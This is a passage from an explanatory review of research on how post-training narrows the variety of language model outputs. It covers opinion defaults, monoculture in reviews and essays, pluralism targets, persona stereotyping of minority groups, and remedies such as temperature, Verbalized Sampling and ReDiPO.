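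On some issues, the default view depends on which model a person uses. *MillStone* (2025) tested nine models on controversial questions, asking each question 90 times without giving arguments for either side. The models nearly agreed on 26 issues, about a quarter of the total. On 12 others, at least two models differed by more than 80 percentage points. For example, seven models overwhelmingly favored withdrawing the US penny, while Llama 3.1 8B favored keeping it in every trial. Each of these eight models showed little or no variety in its answers to this question, even though Llama disagreed with the other seven.

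*Population Fidelity* (2026) describes similar findings by Boelaert and colleagues (2025), who call the pattern "machine bias". They found that the groups a model favoured varied arbitrarily between models and topics. A simple label such as "left-leaning" can therefore fit a model's average answer but poorly predict its answer on a particular issue.

### Praise for every book

Survey questions limit a model to a few options, so they may not show how it behaves when it writes freely. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, compared model-written book reviews with human ones. They use "generative monoculture" to mean that a model's output is less varied than the human-written material it learned from.

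Researchers took 742 books with ten reviews each from the website Goodreads, which the models had probably seen in training, and had each model write up to ten reviews of every book. A classifier then labelled each review as positive or negative.

| Who wrote the reviews | Books with only positive reviews |
|---|---|
| People on Goodreads | 2.8% |
| Llama 2 13B (base model) | 5.9% |
| Vicuna 13B (Llama 2 after SFT) | 44.7% |
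| Llama 2 13B Chat (after RLHF) | 82.1% |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 100% |

The base model came close to the human figure, so the praise can't come from the training text alone. Wu and colleagues conclude that RLHF reduces variety the most. But different developers fine-tuned Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat on different data, so the fine-tuning method may not explain the whole difference between them.

Counting books with only positive reviews makes the gap look larger than counting individual reviews would. If 70% of reviews were positive and books didn't differ in quality, 2.8% of books (0.7¹⁰) would get ten positive reviews out of ten. If 98% were positive, 82% of books would. A change of this size would still be serious, because negative reviews would fall from 30% to 2%, and a reader who asked for one review of a book that divided its readers would almost always get praise.

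### The same argument from different companies

The reviews were both biased and narrow, while the models' essays on public questions were narrow but only slightly biased. *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used 195 debates from the *New York Times*, to which 1,039 invited writers had contributed short essays. Models from five companies wrote essays on the same questions. On questions with two clear sides, 56% of the models' essays supported the proposal, compared with 50% of the human ones.

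The arguments themselves varied far less. Kim and colleagues called a main argument unique if no other essay in the comparison made substantially the same one. 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. In a debate about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping essential hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made this argument, while others wrote about religious purification or how ideas of cleanliness differ between cultures.

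The comparison probably exaggerates the gap between human writers and models. Newspaper editors choose contributors who will disagree, so a random group of writers would have repeated one another more. Kim and colleagues also picked one representative argument for each model from several essays, which hides the model's rarer ideas. The editors' choices matter less for supporting arguments, because the researchers compared these among essays that made the same main argument. In that comparison, 41.0% of the human supporting arguments were unique, compared with 9.1% of the models'.

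Automatic evaluation could reinforce this pattern. Six evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences, compared human-written essays that made a common argument with ones that made a unique argument. The essays with common arguments won in 59% to 75% of debates, although for one evaluator the difference could be due to chance. The study didn't measure the quality of the arguments independently, so the common ones may have been better. But training a model with such evaluators would make rare arguments rarer, whether they were good or bad.

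A model's defaults can also affect what people write with its help. Dhingra cites an experiment by Padmakumar and He (2024) in which essays written with help from an aligned model were more alike in meaning than essays written with a base model. In another, by Anderson and colleagues (2024), different people came up with more similar ideas when they used a language model. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues (2023) in which writing with an opinionated model changed users' views. Defaults can therefore affect public debate even when nobody asks a model for its opinion.

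### Three targets that conflict

Matching public opinion is only one possible aim for a model's default answers. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralism. **Overton pluralism** means an answer presents every reasonable view. It is named after the Overton window, the range of policy ideas the public considers acceptable at a given time. **Distributional pluralism** means a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. **Steerable pluralism** means a model faithfully adopts a perspective on request.

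Suppose 70% of a population hold view A, 28% hold view B and 2% hold view C.

| Kind of pluralism | What one answer contains | Chance that one answer includes C |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | A, B and perhaps C | 100% if C counts as reasonable, otherwise 0% |
| Distributional | One view, drawn in the population's proportions | 2% |
| Steerable | The requested view | Depends on whether the user asks for C |

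If a model matches the population's shares, 98% of its answers leave out C. A reader would need 35 answers to have an even chance of seeing C, and 149 to have a 95% chance. An Overton answer could include C every time, but it couldn't stand in for a survey respondent. A model can't meet both aims with the same prompt, because distributional pluralism requires 70% of answers to express A alone and Overton pluralism allows none to.

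Overton pluralism can also exclude C. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if some evidence supports it or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A view with 2% support might fail the second condition. If a developer required at least 5% support, C would never appear, whereas a distributional model would still express it occasionally.

A model can be steerable with either default, but steerability helps only people who know what to ask for, and a reader who has never heard of C can't ask for it.

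The difference between Overton and distributional pluralism also affects how to read diversity scores. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) classifies answers to yes-or-no questions as "yes", "no" or "both". If a model that used to answer yes half the time and no half the time starts always explaining both sides, its answers become more alike, but each reader sees more views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that longer chatbot answers typically include a few perspectives. Olmo 3's 78% loss of diversity on PRISM therefore doesn't prove that individual readers saw fewer views.

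### When is a narrow default better?

The case for a narrow default is strongest for factual questions. If 2% of people believe something false, a model that matched public opinion would give that false answer to 20,000 of every million users who asked. An Overton answer could also mislead them through false balance, by presenting a fringe claim as equal to a well-supported one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that a model could indicate how much support or certainty each view has, but note that models at the time had difficulty doing this.

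Variety can also conflict with safety and fairness. Some opinions people hold are hateful or dangerous, and a model that reproduced public opinion exactly would express them. Wu and colleagues warn that careless attempts to restore variety could spread such ideas. In customer service, fairness means that two people who ask the same question about a refund should get the same answer.

Narrowing sometimes improves the output. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet solve 100 easy programming problems. The models' solutions were more than twice as likely to be correct as the average human attempt, and they generally ran faster and used less memory. They also relied on fewer algorithms, which most users wouldn't mind. However, Wu and colleagues point out that similar code at many companies could contain the same security flaws.

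These arguments are weaker when a question has no single right answer. Rios-Sialer asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse, and by default the model wrote about a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, more of the stories were about same-sex couples. Even when the story began with a nurse "and his partner", the model sometimes changed the plot to make the nurse a woman. No fact or safety rule requires this. Most nurses are women, so a model that matched the profession would also write mostly about women, but it would sometimes write about male nurses unprompted.

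Rios-Sialer argues that such defaults harm minorities by leaving them out, and harm everyone else by removing a source of original ideas. Another objection to defaults on political questions is that a chatbot can give the same view to millions of people who think they are getting a neutral answer, whereas a newspaper that takes one side has competitors and a known editorial line.

Dhingra proposes treating variation in content as a fault when a task's aim is factual accuracy or safety, and as an advantage when the aim is fair representation or, in most cases, usefulness to the user. One question can involve several of these aims. Someone who asks how to manage severe chronic pain should get the same verified facts and safe doses every time, but also hear about a range of treatments, including medicines and therapy.

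This is more useful than asking for more or less diversity in general, because a developer can restrict one part of an answer and broaden another. But it doesn't settle who decides whether a question is factual or contested, and people on opposite sides of a dispute often disagree about that. It also leaves open whether the variety should appear within each answer or between answers.

### What developers tell their models to do

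Leading developers have mostly had their models give balanced answers by default and other views on request. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing how its Claude models should behave. Under it, Claude should by default give balanced information on political questions and avoid unsolicited opinions. Where there is no empirical or moral consensus, it should try to represent several perspectives, and it should make the best case for most viewpoints if asked. Businesses that build products on Claude can change these defaults within limits.

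In Sorensen and colleagues' terms, this is Overton pluralism by default plus steerability. One reason Anthropic gives is that Claude talks to so many people that promoting its own views could have an outsized effect on society, and Anthropic wants to avoid a "homogenization of views". It also tells Claude not to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy, which matters because a model can be balanced by saying very little. However, if every user receives the same balanced answer, their arguments can still become more alike, as the essays about cleanliness suggest.

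OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as the company's formal framework for model behaviour. When OpenAI presented the 2025 version, it said that users and developers can override most of the guidelines. Under that version, models were to take an objective point of view by default, but also to present perspectives from any part of the opinion spectrum. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, it also prohibited models from steering users by leaving out or selectively emphasising important perspectives. An answer about climate policy, for example, should include both economic and environmental arguments.

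Neither company aims for its models, by default, to express views in proportion to how common they are in the population. This is reasonable for a chatbot, but researchers who use the same models to simulate surveys are using them for a task the developers did not design them for.

Developers' public tests also focus on bias more than narrowness. In November 2025, Anthropic released a test of political even-handedness with prompts covering hundreds of political stances. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more even-handed than GPT-5 and Llama 4 and similar to Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fortune (2025) describes the aim as treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. A model could do this by giving the same two well-written arguments every time and leaving out every view that belongs to neither side. Political pressure also mainly concerns which way models lean.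 Fortune notes that Anthropic published its work while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

Some developers have asked the public what the defaults should be. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review how models behaved on questions about values. It changed or clarified parts of its Model Spec that participants disagreed with, but did not adopt other proposed changes because of practical difficulties. The group was more international than an American survey panel, but about a third of participants lived in the United States and all had to read English. The language requirement excluded most of the world's population, including many people whose views models already match poorly.

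## Can a model speak for a minority group when asked to?

A model can often produce a minority group's view on request, but not reliably. Training a model towards one view can weaken its ability to express another, and its attempt may read like an outsider's imitation. Models are better at estimating a group's average judgement, although their errors tend to grow as the group becomes rarer or more specific. These limits weaken the usual defence of a narrow range of default views, which is that anyone who wants another view can ask for it.

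### One-sided training makes the other side harder to request

Dierking and colleagues also tested this defence in their experiments with one-sided training. For each of six cultural values, such as careful planning versus flexibility, they trained separate copies of each model towards each side. They then asked the copies new questions, using either a default prompt that mentioned no value or a steering prompt that described one side and told the model to answer accordingly, even if it would otherwise recommend something else.

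Of the 2,953 questions, the researchers kept 1,536 for testing, including every question about work or family. Each question had two possible answers and counted as steerable only if the model chose the right one under both instructions. A model that guessed at random would pass about a quarter of the questions, and one that always chose the same side would pass none. The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 before and after SFT on one side. The last column shows the effect of a repair the researchers tried afterwards.

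| Share of test questions | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default answer is on the trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Model follows both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Model recognises which answer fits each side | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability disappeared more slowly than the balanced default. It was 27% after 48 training examples and 0.7% after 1,314. It also ended at about 1% on work and family questions, although the model had never trained on those topics.

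A strong default doesn't have to cost this much. When Dierking and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO, the trained side took over the default almost completely at every setting. But steerability stayed above 80% when the KL penalty had a weight of β = 2, and fell below 25% at β = 0.05. (The paper defines β the other way round, so these values are converted.)

After RLHF on Llama 3.1, the default answer took the trained side on 52% of questions with a penalty of β = 0.2 and on 92% with β = 0.001. With the weakest penalty, a 55% majority in the training labels was enough to raise this share to 70%. Steerability again fell faster under weaker penalties, but only on multiple-choice questions. When the models answered in their own words, those trained with the weakest penalty ended up easier to steer than those trained at β = 0.1, so the link between the penalty and steerability may depend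 on the type of question.

### Can't or won't?

A model might fail to follow an instruction because it can't tell which answer fits, or because it can tell but still gives its usual answer. To separate the two, Dierking and colleagues described one side of a value and asked the model which answer expressed it. The model also failed this recognition test on most of the questions where steering had failed, and refusals accounted for only a small share of the failures.

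Further training on recognition questions alone, the repair in the table, restored steerability and mostly preserved the trained default. In one of the twelve runs, however, the default answer stayed on the trained side for only 35% of questions. The researchers caution that the recognition and steering prompts are worded similarly, so the model may have carried over a skill from one task to a closely related one.

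After SFT, the model could probably still argue for the side its training opposed, though less fully than before. It almost never chose that side's answer from a list. It recognised both answers on 11% of questions, less than it would by guessing, which suggests that it had learned to pick the trained answer whatever the prompt asked. An AI judge also rated its written answers from 1 to 7, where 4 meant neutral and 7 meant full agreement with the requested side. When the prompt asked for the side opposed by training, the score fell from 6.28 before training to 5.12 at the end, which is still above neutral.

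Dierking and colleagues say their set-up isn't meant to describe deployed models, because real post-training combines many goals and values. They also ran each configuration only once. For evidence about released models, they cite Sorensen and colleagues' *Spectrum Tuning* (2026), which found instruction-tuned models less steerable than their base models across a broad set of tasks.

A smaller experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can speak for real groups. It used 719 political questions from Pew surveys on which most very liberal Democrats and most very conservative Republicans disagreed. Before any one-sided training, Llama 3.1 already gave the liberal group's answer to 82% of the test questions, and it could give both groups' answers when instructed to on only 46%. One-sided SFT reduced this steerability to 31%. Recognition rose from 13% to 33% over the same training, so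 a loss of recognition is unlikely to explain the drop. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66%.

### Does the answer sound like a member or an outsider?

A model can follow an instruction to take a group's side and still misrepresent the group. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared models' answers with those of people speaking for themselves and those of people imitating members of a group they didn't belong to, as when a White participant answered as a Black person.

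The study covered 3,200 participants and 16 American identities based on race, gender, age and disability. The researchers told four models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 Chat, to answer from the perspective of someone with a given identity. They collected 100 answers from each source for each group and used six measures of wording, meaning and expressed opinion to check whether the models' answers were closer to those of group members or those of people imitating them.

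The table shows the number of comparisons in which the models were significantly closer to the imitators. The first column covers a question about what it is like to have the identity in American society, and the second covers two political questions per group.

| Identity given to the model | Life in America | Political opinions |
|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
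| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

When GPT-4 answered an immigration question as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about being unable to fully see images of crowds at the border. A sighted person might think of this first, but someone with impaired vision has little reason to mention it when asked about immigration.

Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the training text. People rarely state their identity when they write online, so a model can connect little text to, say, blind authors. Text that uses the word "blind" is often about blind people, and sighted people wrote much of it. The same reasoning could explain the result for White people, who seldom mention their own race, while others do.

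A test using names supports this explanation. When the prompt used a name common among Black Americans, such as Darnell Pierre, instead of the label "Black man", the answers were often closer to what Black participants had written. There were exceptions, and names helped less for White identities. A name can't signal blindness or a non-binary identity, so the method is least useful for two of the groups the models misrepresented most consistently.

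Part of the resemblance may come from the task. The models and the imitators both had to play a role, which encourages anyone to stress the identity, while group members only had to answer the questions. The size of the effect also depends on the question. Wang and colleagues found no such misrepresentation when models judged whether comments were toxic, because identity made little difference to those answers.

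The models also made each group look more uniform than it was, on all questions and nearly all measures. In 100 answers to the same question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 typically covered only three of five possible positions. Models playing non-binary people often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns. One actual participant described using both "he" and "they", and another wrote about misconceptions over who "qualifies" as non-binary.

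When GPT-4's temperature was raised to 1.4, its text became incoherent, but its answers still varied less in meaning than people's. Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, one of the four models, was trained on data without refusals and moralising, yet it also portrayed groups as more uniform than they are, so safety training can't be the only cause.

### Caricatures, and groups whose members all seem alike

*CoMPosT* (2023), a paper on simulated personas, defines caricature as exaggerating the traits that set a group apart, which makes the group easier to identify. A simulated farmer who mentions the weather isn't necessarily a caricature, but one who brings it up in every answer probably is. A test that checks only whether personas differ from one another could reward caricature, because exaggeration makes them easier to tell apart.

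*Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) describes stories by GPT-4 that associated Chinese characters with kung fu and called Latina women "vibrant" and "curvaceous". Penn State researchers found the same kind of benevolent bias, stereotyping that can sound flattering, when they compared chatbots playing members of minority groups with 141 real people. The chatbots' answers combined several culturally typical topics. People might mention one or two of these, but they talked more about their work, children, volunteering and health.

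Newer models have this problem too. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) had several models rate another language variety and Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that developed among young people from different ethnic backgrounds. Some prompts told the models to answer as a member of the group that uses Straattaal. Nearly all the models gave stereotypical ratings overall, and their social class ratings for the two varieties differed by more than 40 points on average. The exception, Qwen3-30B, reversed the stereotype on five of six attributes, apparently because of the ratings it gave when answering as a member of the group.

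Stereotypes can also override an explicit request. *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models* (2026) cites evidence that models sometimes replace the requested position with the attitude they associate with the persona's group. A model asked for the view of a conservative who supports higher taxes might argue against raising taxes. This mostly affects people who disagree with their own group, whom simulated surveys already tend to leave out.

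A related claim is that models describe members of minorities as more alike than members of the majority. In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 52,000 short texts, including stories, biographies and social media profiles, about men and women from four American racial and ethnic groups. They then compared every pair of texts written for the same prompt.

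Texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more similar to one another than texts about White Americans, by 0.33, 0.31 and 0.18 standard deviations respectively. The largest gap means that a random pair of texts about African Americans would be more similar than a random pair about White Americans about 60% of the time. The gap between women and men was only 0.04. Two of the stories about African American men both opened with "In a world divided by prejudice" and had the hero overcome stereotypes through compassion.

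These gaps may partly reflect how researchers measured similarity. *Probability of Differentiation Reveals Brittleness of Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) notes that most such studies produced their embeddings with encoder models, which may have biases of their own. Lee and colleagues got the same result with six other versions of their measure, but all six also relied on encoders, so they could share those biases. The evidence that models flatten every group is therefore stronger than the evidence that they flatten minorities more.

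*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* distinguishes erasure, where a group is missing from a model's output, from stereotyping, where it appears in a distorted form. Mentioning a group more often would not fix stereotyping, and *More of the Same* (2026) warns that it can spread biased portrayals of the group. According to Wang and colleagues, researchers who only want varied ideas don't need demographic personas. In their tests, personas without sensitive traits, such as a cat owner who loves chicken and rice, produced at least as wide a range of answers as demographic personas did.

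### Estimating what a group thinks

A model that is poor at playing a woman may still be good at estimating what share of women would object to a comment. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that models can do this better than human annotators, the people researchers pay to label data. They used 120 online comments, each rated as toxic or not by at least 50 members of the relevant gender group. Models and separate groups of people then estimated what percentage of women, men or non-binary people would call each comment toxic.

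For all three groups, a single estimate from the tested GPT models was more accurate than a single person's estimate, even when that person belonged to the group. People tended to underestimate how many group members would object. Their estimates were even less accurate for another gender, particularly when women estimated men's judgements.

Amin and colleagues explain the result by splitting the average squared error of an estimate into bias² + variance. One woman's yes-or-no rating is an unbiased but very noisy guide to what women think, while a model's estimates are biased but vary little. If 60% of women find a comment toxic, a model that always estimates 80% has a squared error of 0.2² = 0.04, which is also the average squared error from using the mean of six women's ratings (0.6 × 0.4 / 6).

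In the experiment, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own ratings. If women split 60 to 40 on a comment, a sample that small typically misses the true share by 22 to 28 points. The model estimate is a useful improvement for a developer who would otherwise pay one person to label each comment, but it is far less accurate than a proper survey.

Amin and colleagues compared Ministral 3 models before and after post-training and found that post-training cut the variance of the models' estimates roughly tenfold and generally increased their bias. Low variance helps when someone needs a single number, but it also means that asking the same model again does little to correct a wrong estimate.

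Letting a model reason before answering could make it worse at estimating how many members of a group would object to a comment, especially when the group was non-binary people. In the reasoning that Amin and colleagues examined, models often drifted from making that estimate to deciding whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

### Smaller and more specific groups

Amin and colleagues tested how accuracy depends on the group using a second dataset, in which more than 100 people had judged the safety of each of 350 chatbot conversations. The error of one model, GPT-OSS 120B, rose steadily as the target group became more specific, for example from college-educated people to college-educated Black women. It also generally rose as racial groups became less common in the population. This is probably because the model has seen less text about such groups, and a larger share of that text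 consists of stereotypes.

Some of the rise could be noise in the human data. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dataset as having 123 annotators in 48 demographic combinations, or fewer than three per combination on average. With so few people, the human average may be far from the group's true view, so even a perfect model could appear to make large errors.

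This dataset also had no human estimates, so it can't show that people do better than models on small groups. The toxicity comments provide some evidence that they do. Human estimators significantly outperformed most models at identifying how non-binary people's judgements of a comment differed from men's.

The findings of Amin and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are compatible. A model can estimate a group's average without reproducing the differences between the group's members, and Wang and colleagues also found no misrepresentation in tasks like toxicity rating. Open questions about someone's life or politics leave much more room for stereotypes. Amin and colleagues warn against extending their result to contested subjects such as politics and cultural values without further tests.

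Developers are most likely to want a model's help with small groups, because their members are hard to recruit. Xu and colleagues tested whether ratings from persona-prompted models could fill such gaps in training data and found that they matched human ratings moderately well. But a moderate match on average is weak evidence of accuracy for the rarest groups, which have few human ratings to check against.

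### Why accuracy isn't enough

Even if a model imitated a minority group perfectly, it would still be open to the objection that it was speaking in the group's place. Wang and colleagues connect simulated participants to a long history of outsiders speaking for marginalised people. Many autistic people, for example, wanted inclusion and less stigma, but caregivers and relatives who spoke on their behalf often argued for medical treatment. Sighted researchers have also worn blindfolds to simulate blindness, although a blindfolded sighted person doesn't get around the way a blind person does.

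Suppose a model correctly predicts that 80% of a city's blind residents want spoken announcements at bus stops. If the city relies on that figure alone, those residents can't point out a danger the question left out, or change their minds after hearing the alternatives. For much the same reason, a perfect election forecast wouldn't justify cancelling the vote. Wang and colleagues cite Geddes's warning that cheap predictions could make letting people decide for themselves seem increasingly expensive.

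The objection is strongest when an answer matters because of who gives it. Wang and colleagues think replacing people is worst for questions such as what it is like to be a woman in America, and less serious for labelling toxic comments. They accept that simulations can supplement human participants in a pilot study, or spare people from reading distressing material. Amin and colleagues largely agree, although they are much more optimistic about accuracy. They say high-stakes decisions may require those affected to participate directly, and recommend regular human checks in other cases. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) likewise states that its experiments don't justify replacing people in consequential decisions.

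Asking people close to a group only partly substitutes for asking its members. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) reports interviews with caregivers and specialists, who found stereotypes in both what the personas said and how the interface presented them. These observations are valuable, but caregivers and specialists, like the model, are speaking for others.

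*The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), which tests how well models keep different personas apart, notes that developers could use its measurements to imitate particular groups more convincingly. A city could then present simulated support from a minority as if it had consulted members of that group, and more realistic answers would make this harder to notice.

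## Which remedies restore variety, and what do they cost?

Anyone can get more varied answers by asking a model for several at once, together with their probabilities. Developers can restore more than half of the distinct answers that post-training removed, usually with a modest loss of quality. But these remedies don't make each answer as common as it is among people. Doing that requires a target for how often each answer should appear, usually from human data, and the methods that use such targets are at an early stage. A study of teaching materials also shows that some of the regained variety is superficial.

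### Temperature and other sampling settings

Raising the temperature is the simplest remedy, where a model allows it. For one-token answers, a temperature of T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. A higher temperature moves the probabilities closer together but never changes their order.

Suppose people split 60/30/10 between views A, B and C, while a model expresses them 90%, 2% and 8% of the time.

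| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Model at T = 1 | 90% | 2% | 8% |
| Model at T = 3 | 58% | 16% | 26% |
| Model at an extremely high T | 33% | 33% | 33% |

At T = 3 the share of A is nearly right, but the model produces C more often than B, although three times as many people hold B as hold C. No temperature can reverse that order. In longer answers, temperature affects every token, so the order of whole answers can change a little. But that change has no tendency to bring the shares closer to the human ones, and the text eventually becomes incoherent if the temperature keeps rising.

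Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested how much changing the temperature helps a small aligned model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, match Americans' answers to multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. The study measured how far the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match people's, with 0 being a perfect match. The average distance was 0.22. The best single temperature reduced it to 0.17, and the best temperature for each question reduced it to 0.11. However, choosing a temperature for each question requires the human answers, and a researcher who already has them has little need for the model.

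*The Price of Format* (Yun, An and colleagues, 2025) found that answers to open-ended requests stayed alike even at high temperatures. It attributes part of the problem to the chat template, the hidden markers that show a model which text is the user's and where its own reply begins. Minimal formatting gave the most varied output, which fits the finding that an assistant-style opening can make even a base model repeat itself. People who run an open model themselves can leave the template out, but the model is then less reliable on tasks such as school mathematics and following format instructions, where matching the training format matters.

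Other settings limit which tokens the model can draw. Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. This alone removes rare answers, so min-p can add variety only by keeping text coherent at a higher temperature. When Jiang and colleagues tried min-p, most answer pairs stayed very similar, and they concluded that model developers must fix the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues object that one setting's failure is weak evidence about other methods. They add that the human ratings that min-p's developers collected show no gain in diversity over ordinary sampling.

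### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which needs only a different prompt. The user writes "Generate 5 jokes about coffee and their corresponding probabilities" instead of asking for a joke about coffee. In a fuller version, the user also asks the model to sample at random, either from the full distribution or from its tails, where every response should have a probability below 0.10.

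This can work even with a model that always gives its most likely answer, because the new prompt changes what the most likely answer is. Such a model would give the same joke every time if asked for one joke a hundred times. It would also repeat its reply if asked for five jokes with probabilities, but that reply would contain five jokes. The user can keep all five or draw one at random according to the stated probabilities.

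Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for a plain list typically treats the items as equally common, while a model also asked for probabilities draws on what it learned about how common each item is. They tested this by asking for American states. Ordinary prompts kept producing the same few states, such as California and Texas. Averaged over ten trials, the probabilities Claude 4 Sonnet gave closely matched how often each state appears in a large collection of web text (KL divergence of 0.12).

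That is encouraging for a survey but not enough. How often a view appears in text can differ greatly from how many people hold it, because some people write far more than others.

In creative writing, Verbalized Sampling produced texts 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse in meaning as those from ordinary prompts. The table shows how people rated pairs of texts, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), and the results of a test with training data. For that test, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition maths questions per type of prompt, and another model solved them. Three small student models then trained on the solved questions. Without this training, the students averaged 32.8% on three maths benchmarks.

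| What the prompt requested | Poems | Stories | Jokes | Students' maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 1.90 | 2.74 | 1.83 | 30.6% |
| A list of answers | 2.07 | 2.76 | 2.93 | 34.3% |
| Answers with probabilities | 2.39 | 3.06 | 3.01 | 36.1% |
| Answers with probabilities, over several turns | | | | 37.5% |

Training on questions from the ordinary prompt made the student models slightly worse than no training at all, while questions from the best version of Verbalized Sampling added 4.7 points. But much of the benefit came from asking for several answers at once. For jokes, asking for a plain list gave nearly all the improvement, and in maths it gave 3.7 of the 5.5 points between the first and third rows. Asking for probabilities as well mattered more for poems and stories.

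Verbalized Sampling also made simulated people more realistic in one test, where models played people whom a persuader asked to donate to the charity Save the Children. With the method, their donations were distributed more like those of real participants, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model trained on the human conversations. The simulated people still used more complex language than real ones.

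Zhang and colleagues found that the method caused no loss of factual accuracy or safety. The basic version somewhat lowered the quality of creative writing, mainly in smaller models, and quality also drops when a prompt asks for too many answers at once. Larger models gained 1.5 to 2 times as much diversity as smaller ones, so the method may be more useful with newer models than with those tested, which date from 2025 or earlier.

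Users can increase variety further by lowering the maximum probability set in the prompt for each response. That helps a writer looking for an unusual story, but it distorts a sample of opinion because it excludes the answers most people would give.

### Asking for originality

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether simply rewording the prompt increases variety. They asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics and collected 50 answers for each combination of model, topic and prompt. Of the five new prompts, one just added the word "creative", one asked for a metaphor without clichés, one asked for a metaphor from an unexpected domain, and one cast the model as a poet known for startling imagery. The fifth told the model to work out what most language models would write and then write something else.

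All five prompts made the answers more varied, as measured by embeddings. The poet prompt had the strongest effect, increasing the effective number of dimensions of variation in one model's answers from 17.4 to 28.9. Longer answers can't explain this increase, because the poet prompt produced the shortest ones.

The ideas themselves changed less. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label each metaphor's main idea. Among the answers it could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest prompts. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The labeller failed to classify 39% to 45% of the answers to these prompts, compared with 20% before. Some of the unclassified answers may have been too original for its categories and others merely obscure. Nobody rated the answers' quality, so it is unknown whether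 the extra variety made them worse.

### Does the remedy have to come from training?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, without changing the model. This seems to contradict the results with prompts, but they did not try prompts that ask for variety. Their evidence is narrower than their conclusion because it comes from the test in which Olmo 3's reasoning models skipped their written reasoning, at a temperature of 0.6.

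Zhang and colleagues measured the diversity of poems written by Tülu 3 70B and its earlier checkpoints, scoring it as one minus the average similarity, expressed as a percentage. The base model scored 45.4%. With an ordinary prompt, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, about a quarter of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed near 30% throughout post-training, about two thirds of the base model's score.

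Turning off written reasoning doesn't bring variety back, but a suitable prompt can recover much of it. Post-training changes which answers an ordinary prompt produces without erasing the others. Prompting alone still failed to recover a third of the base model's variety. Some of that third was probably poor-quality poetry, so recovering all of it isn't a sensible goal.

Prompts also depend on somebody using them. Jiang and colleagues wanted to fix the problem in training, partly so that users wouldn't have to do anything. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that a provider can add instructions to the system prompt, the hidden text at the start of a conversation, or reword users' requests automatically. But doing this for every request would also vary the answers to questions that need one reliable answer.

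### Learning from the base model's answers

Preference training amplifies small differences in reward, including any credit that raters give to familiar text. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, use the same kind of training to favour unusual answers instead. Their method, ReDiPO, works as follows:

1. The base model and the aligned model each write 16 answers to every prompt. Samuel and colleagues used 5,535 prompts, mostly ones with several good answers.
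2. The aligned model rewrites the base model's answers in its own style but keeps their subject, much as in base-then-refine generation.
3. An AI judge removes unsafe answers, and a reward model removes those that score well below the aligned model's average.
4. A program pairs answers with similar quality scores. In each pair, the preferred answer is the one that is less similar to its closest neighbour among all the answers to that prompt.
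5. The aligned model trains on the pairs with the largest differences in originality, using ordinary DPO.

The two answers in a pair are about equally good, so the training mostly teaches the model to prefer the more unusual one. NoveltyBench, the main test, counts the meaningfully different answers a model gives to the same repeated request.

| Model | Base | Aligned | After ReDiPO | Share of the loss recovered |
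|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 6.00 | 55% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 7.43 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 7.42 | 62% |

These are gains of 134%, 33% and 44% over the aligned models. Samuel and colleagues also asked the aligned models for diverse answers, but the answers were much less diverse than those from the retrained models.

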